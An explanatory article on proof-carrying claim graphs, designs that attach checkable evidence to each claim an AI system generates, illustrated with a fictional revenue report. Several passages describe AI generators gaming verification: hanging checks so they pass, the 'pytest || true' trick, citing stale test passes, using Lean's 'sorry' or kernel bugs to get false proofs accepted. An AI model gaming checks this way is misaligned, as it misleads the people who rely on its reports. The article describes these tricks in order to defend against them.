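# Proof-carrying claim graphs: attaching checkable evidence to each claim in AI-generated knowledge

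## What a proof-carrying claim graph is

A proof-carrying claim graph stores an AI system's assertions as separate claims, rather than as the continuous prose of an ordinary report, so that someone else can check them one by one. Each claim is stored with links to the claims it depends on, any evidence for it, and a record of whether that evidence passed a check. A reader who doubts the conclusion can follow the links back to a file, a calculation or a quotation, or find that a claim has no support.

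Each node of the graph is a *claim*, a single statement that a reader can judge true or false by itself. A *dependency* is a link that marks one claim as support for another. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes a dependency as an arrow, c′ → c, meaning that the argument for c relies on c′, and allows no cycles, so no claim can end up supporting itself. *Evidence* is whatever comes with a claim so that someone other than its author can check it. A *checker* is a deterministic program that accepts or rejects evidence by fixed rules. Where no fixed rules fit, many designs use a *model verifier*, an AI model that judges whether the evidence supports the claim and can err unpredictably. The *status* of a claim is the recorded result, such as verified, refuted, unverified, or stale. The *generator* is the AI system that writes the claims. It usually proposes their evidence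 as well, and the design treats it as unreliable.

A node needs more than a sentence, because the generator could reword the sentence after it was checked. In *EULER*, Ren (2026) describes a system of AI agents that works on mathematical conjectures. Each node in that system has an exact statement, its assumptions, a version and its evidence. Changing the statement creates a new version, and the old evidence stays with the old version. *Assay* (2026), a design for software that AI helps to write, ties a claim such as "the tests pass" to a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes when the code changes. Its evidence is what the tool observed (the command that ran, its exit code, a hash of the output and the number of tests), not anyone's assurance that the claim is true.

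The term has no standard definition. It covers a family of designs, most of them from 2025 and 2026, whose builders use other names, such as evidence graphs, certificates and claim attestations. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, use "proof-carrying output" for an answer delivered with a machine-checkable proof. The builders also disagree on what "proof" means. For some of Ren's claims, it is a formal derivation that a proof-checking program has accepted. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, a claim is "proven" when its evidence verifies and an attested record in that evidence matches the claim. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, allows a citation-type claim to rest on a source address, a verbatim excerpt and the time of retrieval. Sun and colleagues say their certificates are not an end-to-end proof system, because AI models still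 interpret the task and audit the evidence.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from software security. In the mid-1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted an operating system's kernel, its privileged core, to safely run programs from untrusted sources. Their test case was the packet filter, a small routine that decides whether an application wants each incoming network packet. A packet filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a stray write to memory also does the most damage there. Interpreting the program and checking every memory access is safe but slow. A cryptographic signature shows who wrote the program, but Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that trusted people make mistakes too.

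Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, put the burden of proof on the supplier. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The consumer (here the kernel's designer) publishes a safety policy. It states what the kernel guarantees when the program starts, for instance which memory addresses the program may read. It gives the permitted axioms. And it fixes a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the safety predicate, whose truth implies that the program never breaks the rules.
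2. The producer writes the program, computes its safety predicate, finds a proof of that predicate by whatever means it likes, and sends program and proof together.
3. The consumer computes the safety predicate again from the program it received, and a small checker tests whether the enclosed proof really proves that predicate.
4. If the proof passes, the kernel runs the program at full speed, with no further safety checks.

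In one of their examples, the kernel gives a user's program the address of a table entry made of two words, a tag and a data word. The program may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The example program uses seven instructions to add one to the data word when the tag is not zero. Its safety predicate is the claim that, for every starting state the kernel might supply, the two addresses the program reads are readable, and the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. Checking the proof of this predicate took 1.4 milliseconds.

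The third step makes the scheme robust, and it means the kernel doesn't have to rely on the producer's honesty or competence. If someone alters the program in transit, its safety predicate will very probably change and the old proof will no longer match it. If someone alters the proof, it will be invalid or will prove something other than the safety predicate. If someone alters both and the check still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy, so the kernel can run it safely.

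A passed check still depends on some things being correct, and together these are called the *trusted base*. In Necula's scheme, the consumer trusts the implementation of the checker, which was about five pages of C code, and the soundness of the consumer's own policy. The consumer does not have to trust the producer, its compiler or its theorem prover (the program that searches for proofs), which makes the scheme attractive when the producer is a language model. Because the policy is part of the trusted base, if the kernel's designer forgets a rule, a valid proof gives no protection on that point. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a cryptographic analogue for the actions of AI agents and similarly warns that a valid certificate does not show that the specification was the right one.

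### Why checking can cost less than finding

Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a safety proof for a packet filter when it needed no human help. Checking the proofs for their four filters took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds each, less than a two-thousandth of the time. Finding a proof takes longer because the prover has to search. At each step it must choose which rule to apply and to what, and many choices lead nowhere. The finished proof lists only the choices that worked, so the checker just confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by the stated rule. Because it doesn't have to search, the checker can also be a program short enough to trust.

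Necula writes only that proof checking "is believed to be much easier" than proof generation. The hard work moves to the producer, who in general must work out facts about every loop in the program, and there is no simple procedure for finding them.

Attaching evidence to AI output seems useful because the generator can use a lot of computation on the search and leave the reader a quick check. How much work this saves the reader depends on the evidence. A formal proof can take vastly less work to check than to find. A reader can check a recorded calculation by running it again, which takes about as much computation as the final run did, but saves the reader from having to find the right data and formula. Confirming that a quotation appears in its source takes a moment, but deciding whether it supports the claim may take as much thought as writing the claim.

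### From programs to sentences about the world

In *PAGR* (2026), which deals with retrieving facts for language models, the consumer still demands a checkable witness that an object satisfies a declared policy, but the object is "an inferred fact rather than executable code". This difference limits what a policy can establish. A kernel designer can fully define memory safety, because the machine has a finite set of instructions and the designer decides which addresses are off limits. But no policy can settle whether "prices rose 8% on 1 July" is true, because that depends on what shops and customers did, which the checker's rules cannot determine.

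Builders therefore check a proxy for correctness. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification. *Semantic* verification would show that a statement is true of the external world, for example that a diagnosis is right. *Computational* verification shows that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs, for example that a certain weighted share of the claims in a graph has support. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, arguing that semantic verification would require formalizing the world.

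Other designs have much the same limits on what they can check. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis system in which an AI agent can ground a sentence in data only by attaching it to a value that exists in the running program. This enforces *provenance*, the record of where something came from and what was done to it. The agent can still describe the value misleadingly, but the link is visible for someone to inspect. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) applies Necula's scheme to scientific claims and notes that acceptance by its checker does not establish that the claims are true, the evidence is accurate, the policy suits the purpose, or the formal version matches the prose.

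A claim graph gives a weaker guarantee than proof-carrying code, whose best feature is that any program that passes the check is safe, because the policy defines safety. In a claim graph, the policy defines a substitute for truth, such as "this number came from that file" or "this passage appears at that address", so a claim can pass and still be false. The check may be *sound*, meaning that every claim that passes has the property checked, but most readers will take "verified" to mean more than that.

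The trusted base also grows to include the source files, the programs that read them, whoever or whatever translated the sentence into checkable form, and any model used as a verifier. Koomullil's remedy is to name the assumptions, which does not make them true but lets an auditor see what to check. Of the 46 formal declarations in his software, 17 depend on no axioms. The rest depend on three standard axioms, on assumptions the software declares by name, or on both. Five of the named assumptions will remain however much of the mathematics he completes, including that the system has correctly split an answer into claims and correctly judged whether two wordings mean the same thing.

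### Five claims about a company's revenue

In the following fictional example, an AI system reports on a company's third quarter and makes five claims.

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Third-quarter revenue was $112.3 million, against $100.0 million a year before. | no other claim | The ledger file, its hash, and the query that reads the two totals |
| C2. Revenue grew 12.3%. | C1 | The calculation 112.3/100.0 − 1, in a form anyone can run again |
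| C3. Prices rose 8% on 1 July. | no other claim | The article's address, the passage, and the date of retrieval |
| C4. Volume therefore grew about 4.0%. | C2, C3 | The calculation 1.123/1.08 − 1, with the stated assumption that revenue is price times volume |
| C5. Most of the growth came from higher prices. | C3, C4 | A written argument, with a reviewer's verdict or a probability |

Only C1 and C3 rest directly on outside sources. Arrows run from C1 to C2, from C2 and C3 to C4, and from C3 and C4 to C5, so the news article supports the final claim both directly and through the volume figure. If the ledger is wrong, C3 still stands and the other four claims are in doubt. If the article is wrong, only C1 and C2 still stand. The status each claim should then receive depends on rules that differ between designs. The article says "list prices", but C3 omits the word "list".

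The claims also differ in how much a check can settle. For C2, checking the arithmetic checks the whole step. For C4, a proof checker could confirm that if revenue is price times volume and the two growth figures are right, then volume grew by between 3.9% and 4.1%, but it could not confirm that the figures are right.

C5 is partly arithmetic. Of the 12.3 points of growth, the price rise alone would give 8.0 and the volume rise alone about 4.0, with the remaining 0.3 due to the two together. Price therefore has the larger share however the remainder is divided. But "came from" can also mean that revenue would have grown much less if prices had not risen. Customers might have bought more at the old prices, in which case the price rise added less than its arithmetical share. Neither the ledger nor the article shows whether they would have.

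What belongs in the right-hand column is the main point on which designers differ, and there are four views:

- **Machine-checked proof.** A claim should carry a formal derivation that a small proof checker accepts, as the arithmetic of C4 could.
- **Recorded computation.** A claim should carry the data and code that produced it, so that anyone can run C2 again from the ledger and compare the result.
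- **Cited sources.** A claim should carry a pointer to the passage it relies on, as C3 does and as nanopublications, small published records that pair one assertion with its provenance, did before the current AI designs.
- **Calibrated probability.** A claim such as C5 should carry a number that past results bear out, so that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% prove true.

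## How a claim gets its status and how status passes to other claims

Even a simple claim such as C1 can be wrong because the query read an old copy of the ledger, used the wrong quarter, or left out a subsidiary. Designers therefore break a claim into smaller conditions, check each one separately, and combine the outcomes by a fixed rule. That rule determines what a reader learns when a check crashes, evidence is missing, or something the claim depends on turns out to be false.

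### From checks to a status

Sun and colleagues work this out in detail for a system that judges an AI agent's finished work. One AI model splits the work into claims, and another turns each claim into *obligations*, conditions that should together guarantee the claim. A critic model then looks for a case where every obligation holds but the claim is false, which means an obligation is missing, or where the claim is true but an obligation fails, which means that obligation is too strict. If a problem remains unresolved after the last round, the claim stays unverified.

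Every obligation has a severity, which is "must" if the task makes acceptance depend on it and "should" otherwise. It also requires a minimum kind of evidence. *Record* evidence comes from the log of the agent's actions, and *world* evidence comes from examining what the agent delivered. For C1, a log entry showing that a query returned 112.3 is record evidence, while running the query again on the ledger file gives world evidence. Record evidence can neither satisfy nor refute an obligation that calls for world evidence, because the log can be accurate even when the delivered result is wrong, for instance if the agent later overwrote the file.

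Other models propose a check, run it and review the run. The outcome is *holds*, *refuted*, *unavailable* (nobody can check this in the captured environment) or *failed* (the check or its review did not finish). An ordinary program, not a model, then works down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

| Outcomes of the claim's checks | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| At least one "must" condition is refuted | Refuted |
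| The claim has at least one obligation, and all of them hold | Verified |
| At least one check is unavailable, and any others hold | Partial |
| Anything else, including any failed check | Unverified |

A refuted "should" counts as unavailable, so it can lower a claim to partial but cannot refute it.

A crash, a timeout or garbled output always gives *failed*, and a failed check can never help a claim pass. If an unfinished check counted as a pass, an agent could get a bad program approved by making it hang whenever someone tested it. The second line requires at least one obligation because "all the checks held" is trivially true of a claim with no checks. The program records a contrary result from a weak test as a failed check rather than a refutation.

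If a claim has a single obligation and its check is unavailable, the third line of the formula gives it the status "partial", which ranks above "unverified", even though nobody has checked anything. Readers need to see the individual outcomes to know how much support a partial claim has.

The final claim, that the delivered work does what the task asked, stays unverified if all its checks hold but rest only on the log. If some of the evidence, such as a careful reading of the code, is weaker than a conclusive test, the claim is marked "supported" instead of "verified", and the certificate lists the assumptions a sceptic would have to grant. A model still judges whether each piece of evidence is good enough.

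### Three values for messages between agents

*PCM*, the protocol for messages between AI agents, gives each claim one of only three values, which from lowest to highest are *failed*, *unproven* and *proven*. The sending agent chooses which log records to attach, and the receiver gives the claim the highest value that any of them supports. A claim is unproven if it comes without evidence, or if the only matching record is the agent's own report. In a benchmark of messages from real runs, all 72 claims backed only by the agent's own report were rated unproven. A claim fails if it is malformed, if its evidence does not verify, or if no attached record matches it.

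The word "failed" therefore means different things in the two systems. Sun and colleagues use it for a check that did not finish, which leaves the claim open. In *PCM* it describes the claim itself, and one failed claim is enough for the receiver to reject the whole message. A failed claim may still be true, and an honest sender who attaches the wrong record gets a worse result than one who attaches nothing.

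*PCM* also rejects some claims before looking at any evidence. The command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, so even a genuine record of its success doesn't show that the tests passed. *PCM* therefore marks a claim that relies on this command as "failed", whether or not the sender attaches evidence. Otherwise a sender could get the milder status "unproven" by leaving the evidence out. If nothing in a message has failed but something is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the unproven part as testimony.

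*PCM* takes the best result among records because each record is another way of showing the same fact. Sun and colleagues in effect take the worst result among obligations because the claim needs all of them. When one claim supports another, it also matters whether the supporting claims are alternatives or are all needed.

### When a premise falls

Sun and colleagues give an intermediate claim the lowest status found among the claim itself and everything it depends on. Writing v(c) for the status a reader should see:

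v(c) = min(own status of c, v of each premise of c)

with refuted lowest, then unverified, partial and verified. A claim's own status means only that it holds if its premises do. The arithmetic of C2 remains correct when C1 turns out to be false, so C2 keeps its own status of verified, but the reader sees "refuted". The system stores the own status and computes the other when someone reads the graph. RigorGraph, a software package for recording research claims, has a simpler rule of the same type. A claim that synthesises others can be verified only while every claim it depends on is verified.

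"Refuted" is too strong a word for C2, since a claim that loses its support may still be true. Tether, the system described in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), handles this better. When a stored "pass" loses its support, Tether treats it as unsettled rather than false, and the agent must check again before relying on it. That seems the right rule for a report that people will read claim by claim. The minimum rule is defensible if "refuted" describes the argument for a claim, but most readers will take it to mean that the claim is false.

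Sun and colleagues exempt the final claim from the minimum rule. A model writes the final claim's obligations from the task description and basic facts about the files as they were before work began. The model does not see the agent's argument, so the agent cannot swap the goal for an easier one. The checks then examine the delivered work directly. If an agent gives a bad reason for a program that passes every check, the program may still be right, and the bad reason removes only one line of support.

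This exemption makes sense when there is a finished product to test, but it would be a mistake for C5. Nobody can test "most of the growth came from higher prices" without figures for prices and volume, so an exempt C5 could keep its status after C3 and C4 had both lost theirs.

### Truth maintenance

AI researchers faced the same problem with programs that try out assumptions and must work out what to give up when one fails. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system recorded the reasons for each conclusion, which he called justifications, and used them to trace the consequences of a change. Each statement was *in* (believed) or *out* (not believed, but not necessarily false). When a justification lost its support, the system relabelled the statements that depended on it, except those that had another good justification.

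Doyle's approach requires the statements currently believed to be consistent with one another. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed that requirement by labelling every statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Take four assumptions behind the revenue report:

- L: the ledger figures are right.
- N: the news article is right about prices.
- M: the step to C4 is sound, because revenue is price times volume.
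- A: the written argument for C5 is sound.

Now suppose the company's published price list, P, also shows an 8% rise. The labels are then:

| Claim | Holds if we assume |
|---|---|
| C1, C2 | L |
| C3 | N, or P |
| C4 | L, M and N, or L, M and P |
| C5 | L, M, A and N, or L, M, A and P |

If the article turns out to be wrong, the system deletes the sets that contain N, and every claim still has at least one set left. *CATMS* (DeCoste, 1991) gives four conditions for a correct label. No set may contain a known contradiction, the claim must hold under every listed set, every situation in which the claim holds must include a listed set, and no listed set may contain another. The last condition excludes "N and P" from C3's label.

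If the price list showed a rise of 6% instead, N and P could not both be right. De Kleer's system would record the pair as a *nogood*, a combination to avoid, and would drop only conclusions that depend on both. C1 and C2 would be unaffected. Until someone determined which source was right, the graph could hold two versions of C4, with volume growth of 4.0% based on the article and 5.9% based on the price list. Doyle's system would have to choose one version before continuing.

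This flexibility can make labels grow very quickly. If a claim needs ten premises and each has two alternative sources, its label can contain 1,024 sets.

Language-model agents with long-term memories now face the problem that Doyle's records solve. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a software library passes verification, partly because it uses a model signed with a valid key. Twenty-two chat sessions later, the user shares a security notice that the key has been revoked. The notice mentions only the key, and the agent's memory still contains the accurate record that the library passed.

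Tether adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions the verdict rests on. Before an agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store and marks a passing verdict as unsettled if anything upstream has failed or has a newer version. In simulated histories, an agent with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had a failure somewhere upstream. With Tether, it published 0.3%. Tether took 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Throwing out every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

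The 0.3% rate depends on good links between claims. When users stated the dependencies in a different session from the verdicts, the rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. A missing link is worse than an unnecessary one, because it leaves a bad verdict in place rather than just adding a check.

Following links is easier than recording them correctly. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which applies a dependency record to conversations, found every statement affected by a retraction when the recorded dependencies were correct, in less than a microsecond per search. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language, where a language model has to infer how new evidence affects existing memories. Claim graphs share this weakness because the generator usually writes the links. If it omits the arrow from C1 to C2, no rule for passing on status will catch the error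 when the ledger proves wrong.

### Joint and alternative support

A list of everything that contributed to a conclusion does not show whether the conclusion still holds when one item fails. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, show this with a small database. Two rows of a query's answer, (d, e) and (f, e), both draw on the same two input rows, r and s. The query can also produce (d, e) from r alone and (f, e) from s alone. If r is unreliable, (d, e) loses its support, but (f, e) can still be derived from s, even though the two rows have identical lists of sources.

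The support for a claim can be written as a polynomial by multiplying inputs used together and adding alternative derivations. The support for (d, e) is 2r² + rs, because two of its derivations use r twice and a third uses r and s together. The support for (f, e) is 2s² + rs. Setting r to zero reduces the first polynomial to zero and the second to 2s².

A *semiring* is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual laws of arithmetic, but without subtraction. The same polynomial can be evaluated in any semiring. Evaluating it with "or" for plus and "and" for times shows whether the row can still be derived. Evaluating it with whole numbers gives the number of copies of the row. If the database contains r five times and s once, 2r² + rs gives 55 copies of (d, e).

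Statuses can be combined this way too, with plus taking the better of two statuses and times taking the worse. Times is then the weakest-link rule of Sun and colleagues for joint support, and plus is the best-record rule of *PCM* for alternatives. The weakest-link rule alone has no plus, so it treats all premises as joint. Under that rule, if C3 rested on separate claims about the article and the price list, refuting either would refute C3. In the polynomial, C3 is N + P and C4 is LM(N + P), so removing N reduces C4 to LMP.

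Substituting probabilities directly into 2r² + rs can give the wrong answer. If r is correct with probability 0.5 and s, independently, with probability 0.1, the result is 0.55, which is too high. Green and colleagues instead treat r and s as events, read plus as "or" and times as "and", and calculate the probability at the end. The expression becomes "(r and r) or (r and s)", which is equivalent to r, so the correct probability is 0.5.

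### How doubt accumulates

In the original example, without the price list, C5 depends on four things that could fail: C1, C3, the step to C4 and the step to C5. C2 follows from C1 by arithmetic, so it adds no doubt. If each of the four holds with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them hold depends on how their possible failures are related.

| Rule or assumption | Four links | Twenty links |
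|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Independent failures | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Unknown dependence | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 |

If four links each hold with probability 0.95 and fail independently, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the chance that the support fails can be anywhere from 5%, if all the failures happen together, to 20%, if no two ever do. With twenty such links, the upper limit on the chance of failure reaches 100%, so the lower limit on the probability that the support holds is zero.

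The weakest-link figure is thus the most favourable one the numbers allow. It does no harm where the links are certain, as in a chain of correct arithmetic. But twenty links that each have a 5% chance of being wrong can all have the status "verified", and the minimum rule then gives the conclusion the same status. A graph that reports only the lowest status should at least report how many fallible links the conclusion depends on.

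Multiplying one claim at a time can also err in the other direction, giving a probability that is too low. The support for C4 has probability 0.95³, or 0.857. Multiplying that by 0.95 for C3 and 0.95 for the final step gives 0.77 for C5, but this counts C3 twice, once directly and once through C4. Keeping the symbols until the end avoids the mistake, because "N and N" simplifies to N.

If we restore the price list as a second source for C3, also at 0.95, the chance that at least one source is right rises to 0.9975, and the support for C5 rises from 0.81 to about 0.86. This again assumes that the sources are independent. If the reporter copied the figure from the price list, an error in the list makes both sources wrong, and the gain disappears. A rule can account for this only if the graph records the sources' common origin.

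These figures are the chances that C5's stated support holds, not the probability that C5 is true. If prices actually rose 9%, C3 is false and the volume figure is wrong, but price still accounts for most of the growth. To get the probability that C5 is true, one would have to add the probability that its support fails but the conclusion is still right.

### When evidence goes stale

A claim can also lose its status when something changes after the check. In its benchmark, *PCM* accepted only 10 of 712 false claims, all of this kind. A test suite had passed, then the code changed and the suite failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. *PCM* accepted the claim because the record of that pass was genuine, and a *PCM* claim covers only whether something happened, not whether it still holds.

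*Assay* handles this case by storing with each claim a hash that covers everything the code depends on. It hashes the files in each module (a directory of code), then combines the result with the combined hashes of the modules that module imports. A change to any direct or indirect import therefore changes the module's combined hash. A claim stores the combined hash from the time it was checked, and is *fresh* while that hash matches the current one and *stale* otherwise.

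Barring a hash collision, this binding is sound, because any change to a recorded dependency makes the claim stale. It is also minimal, because changes elsewhere do not make the claim stale. The binding tracks content rather than meaning, so even editing a comment in a dependency makes the claim stale. The guarantee covers only dependencies that the program finds, and for most languages *Assay* finds imports by matching text patterns, which miss some.

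*Assay* compares the combined hash with two simpler choices on five public code repositories, with one claim per module and random edits to four modules at a time. Tying claims to the whole repository meant checking every claim again after any edit. Tying each claim only to its own module meant fewer checks, but missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed one. With the combined hash, between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims needed a new check, depending on the shape of the repository. The figure was 7.9% for FastAPI, which is wide and shallow, so a random edit rarely touches anything that a given module depends on. It was 66.3% for Axum, where the modules form a deep chain and most edits touch something that a given module depends on.

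Staleness in *Assay* is separate from the reviewers' verdict. A claim starts as attested, or as failed if its command reported an error. A reviewer other than its author can accept it, dispute it, refute it or pass it to a human. The program works out the current status from the log of these events each time, and separately compares the hashes to check for staleness. A claim can therefore be both accepted and stale, meaning that someone approved it and the code has changed since. Nobody can accept a stale claim again until someone produces new evidence. For Sun and colleagues, by contrast, "stale" is itself a status, and revising a claim marks everything downstream as stale.

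If the company revises its ledger, *Assay*'s rule marks C1, C2, C4 and C5 in the revenue graph as stale, but not C3. If each claim depended only on the hash of its own source, only C1 would go stale, and C2, C4 and C5 would keep statuses based on the old ledger. If every claim depended on the whole graph, someone would have to recheck the news article, which the revision doesn't affect.

A stale claim may be true or false, so it has to be checked again. If third-quarter revenue in the new ledger is $110.0 million, revenue grew 10.0% and volume grew 1.9%, so C5 is still true even though the figures in C1, C2 and C4 are wrong. If revenue is $118.0 million, volume grew 9.3%, more than prices did, so C5 is also false.

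Hashes detect changes only in what the graph has stored. If the newspaper prints a correction on another page, the saved article keeps its hash and C3 looks fresh. A person or model has to notice that the correction bears on C3. *TRACE* (2026), a system for the memories of AI agents, does this by first listing earlier statements that a new observation might undermine, then testing each one against the observation. A later chat about train travel does not undermine a saved itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can undermine a recommendation made for the old one, even if the recommendation was right when the agent made it.

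## The case for machine-checked proof

In many claim graphs, a language model writes the links between claims, and a language model also decides whether the evidence is good enough. The case for formal proof is that it can replace the model in both jobs. A small deterministic program checks every step and gives the same answer whoever wrote the proof, so a generator can't get a bad proof accepted by sounding convincing or by trying repeatedly. If a model verifier wrongly accepts one bad argument in a thousand, at random, a generator that submits several thousand will probably get one through, but a sound checker will reject them all. On this view, other kinds of evidence may give a reader good reason to believe a claim, but only a proof gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the generator's honesty or skill.

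### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Every object in Lean has a type; for example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its objects are its proofs. Proving a statement therefore means constructing an object of that type, called a *proof term*.

The arithmetic of C4, the claim about sales volume in the revenue report, could look like this:

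```
theorem C4 (v : ℝ) (h : 1.123 = 1.08 * v) :
    1.039 < v ∧ v < 1.041
```

Here v is this year's volume divided by last year's. The premise, h, combines the 12.3% growth in revenue, the 8% rise in prices and the assumption that revenue is price times volume. The theorem is that for any real number v, if 1.123 equals 1.08 times v, then v lies between 1.039 and 1.041. A proof term for it is a function that takes a number v and a proof of h and returns a proof of the conclusion. One way to prove this is to multiply each bound by 1.08. If v were 1.039 or less, 1.08v would be at most 1.12212, and if v were 1.041 or more, 1.08v would be at least 1.12428. Both contradict the premise that 1.08v equals 1.123.

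People rarely write proof terms by hand. A person or a model types short commands, called tactics, such as "solve this by linear arithmetic", and Lean's outer layers turn them into a term. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, then works out the type of the term by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it.

In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) have a language model sketch a proof and let an outside solver fill a gap only if it returns a certificate that a small checker accepts. But the program that translates each gap into the solver's format is still part of the trusted base, and they call such translation a common source of subtle errors.

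### Lemmas as a graph

Formal proof also gives a claim graph a reliable list of dependencies. Every lemma a proof uses appears in the proof term, so a program can read the links from the term. An ordinary claim graph has only the links that the generator wrote. In Lean, someone could enter the ledger totals, the price rise and the revenue formula as axioms and prove C4 from them. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms would then return all three, regardless of which sources the generator had listed.

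Mathematicians also use graphs to plan long formal proofs. A *blueprint*, made with software by the mathematician Patrick Massot, is an account of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Its author tags each definition and lemma with the results it uses and the name of its Lean counterpart, and the software draws the graph. Colours show the status of each lemma:

- A blue border means that the statement is ready for someone to formalize.
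- A green border means that the statement is in Lean.
- A green fill means that the proof is in Lean too.
- A darker green fill means that Lean also has the proofs of everything the lemma rests on.

The lighter fill corresponds to a claim's own status in Sun and colleagues' system, and the darker fill corresponds to its status after everything upstream has been checked. In late 2023, Terence Tao and a group of volunteers used a blueprint to formalize a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, in combinatorics, in about three weeks. A volunteer could pick one lemma and prove it without following the rest. But a blueprint's author types the arrows and marks the finished parts by hand, so the colours only show progress, and the evidence is the kernel's check of the final theorem.

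### What a passed check guarantees

If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the English sentence.

The axioms a proof uses need checking because Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which it treats as an axiom that proves any statement. Lean only prints a warning when `sorry` is used, so a generator could "prove" every claim with it. Koomullil counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and an audit confirms that every axiom it uses, directly or through a lemma, is on a declared list. Ren's EULER system runs a similar audit whenever it replays a proof.

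Counting "sorry" placeholders in a Lean proof is a weaker test than listing the axioms the proof depends on. When OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the repository contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. But a proof with no "sorry" can still rely on an axiom with another name that assumes the hard part. Listing the axioms would reveal both the placeholders and any such axiom.

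Some added axioms are well-known theorems. One of Koomullil's certificates assumes a version of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality because Lean's mathematical library does not yet include the form he needs. If he misstates it, the axiom may be false and contradict the others, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. His software avoids a Lean feature that runs a compiled program and records its answer as an axiom. Using it would mean trusting the compiler too.

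Kernels have had bugs too. Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, has a public list of critical ones, and *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that people had found about one a year. In 2013, Coq users derived a contradiction from an apparently harmless axiom, which says that two statements are equal if they imply each other. They could do this because Coq's rules for recursive definitions were too permissive. Lean has the same principle among its standard axioms but handles recursion differently. A mathematician is unlikely to prove a false theorem by stumbling on such a bug, but a generator trained to get proofs accepted might find one. It therefore makes sense to check important proofs again with a second, independently written kernel.

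In the revenue report, only the arithmetic of C2 and C4 can be proved this way, with the figures from C1 and C3 as assumptions. C5 could be proved once someone defined "most of the growth came from higher prices" as an inequality between two numbers, but readers are likely to dispute whether that definition is right.

### EULER: four kinds of evidence

EULER takes a recent conjecture, translates it into a field of mathematics with better tools, and tries to carry the result back. Since evidence stays with the version of the statement it was made for, a Lean proof of last week's lemma can't support this week's stronger one. Ren argues that a single "verified" flag would merge several questions, and keeps four records for each claim:

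| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Machine | Can an independent checker replay the proof or program? |
| Semantic | Does the formal or translated statement express the original one? |
| Independent review | Do reviewers accept the critical steps of the argument? |
| Composition | Do the partial results together imply the parent claim? |

The composition record is necessary because correct lemmas may not together prove the parent claim. One lemma may show that some object has property A and another that some object has property B, when the parent claim requires a single object with both. Or the lemmas may cover every case except the smallest. EULER lists each part of the parent claim's range next to the lemma that covers it, and treats the parent as complete only when every part is covered.

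In one run, EULER refuted a conjecture about sequences in finite groups by finding a 12-element sequence that violates it. A program examined all 4,095 non-empty selections from the sequence, a second program repeated the calculation, and a mathematician confirmed that the sequence meets each condition of the conjecture. An earlier encoding had treated repeated elements as a single element, but EULER's tests caught the mistake before the main search.

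EULER resolved 13 of 120 conjectures. Lean covered the critical reasoning in only 3. Another 3 rest on a program or certificate that an independent implementation reproduced, and the other 7 rest on the separate judgments of two mathematicians. So most of the results depend on human review, even in pure mathematics and in a system built around Lean.

Ren also tested whether 26 results that had passed a checker in their translated form settled the original conjectures. Accepting all of them on the check alone would have given 16 correct conclusions and 10 wrong ones. EULER's usual tests cut the wrong conclusions to 3 but also blocked 3 correct ones, and a stricter rule let through 12 correct conclusions and no wrong ones. These numbers are small and come from the system's own builders. In the 3 wrong conclusions from EULER's main run, the checked result was valid but had been applied too broadly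 or in the wrong logical direction.

### Eigenius: checking proofs on entry

*Eigenius* (Will, Brown and Fuchs, 2026) builds proof checking into a database. Each record has one of four grades. A *declared* record rests on someone's assertion, an *observed* one on an outside source, and a *derived* one on a recorded computation from supported premises. A *verified* record carries a formal proof that the database itself has rechecked. The database accepts a statement as true only if it has a verified proof. It treats observations as assumptions, so it can hold two contradictory measurements without making every statement provable.

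When someone submits a Lean proof, the database makes three checks before it stores the claim as verified:

1. A small proof checker written in Rust, separate from Lean's own kernel, checks the proof.
2. The database confirms that each of its own terms in the theorem corresponds to a class in the stored data.
3. It compares the hash of the archived definitions with the hash on record.

The second and third checks prevent a generator from attaching a valid proof of a theorem about something other than the claim. These checks concern only definitions, so they can show that a theorem is about revenue as the database defines it, but not that a revenue figure is correct.

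Unlike Lean, which treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, Eigenius keeps them distinct, because an auditor wants to know which grounds a claim has.

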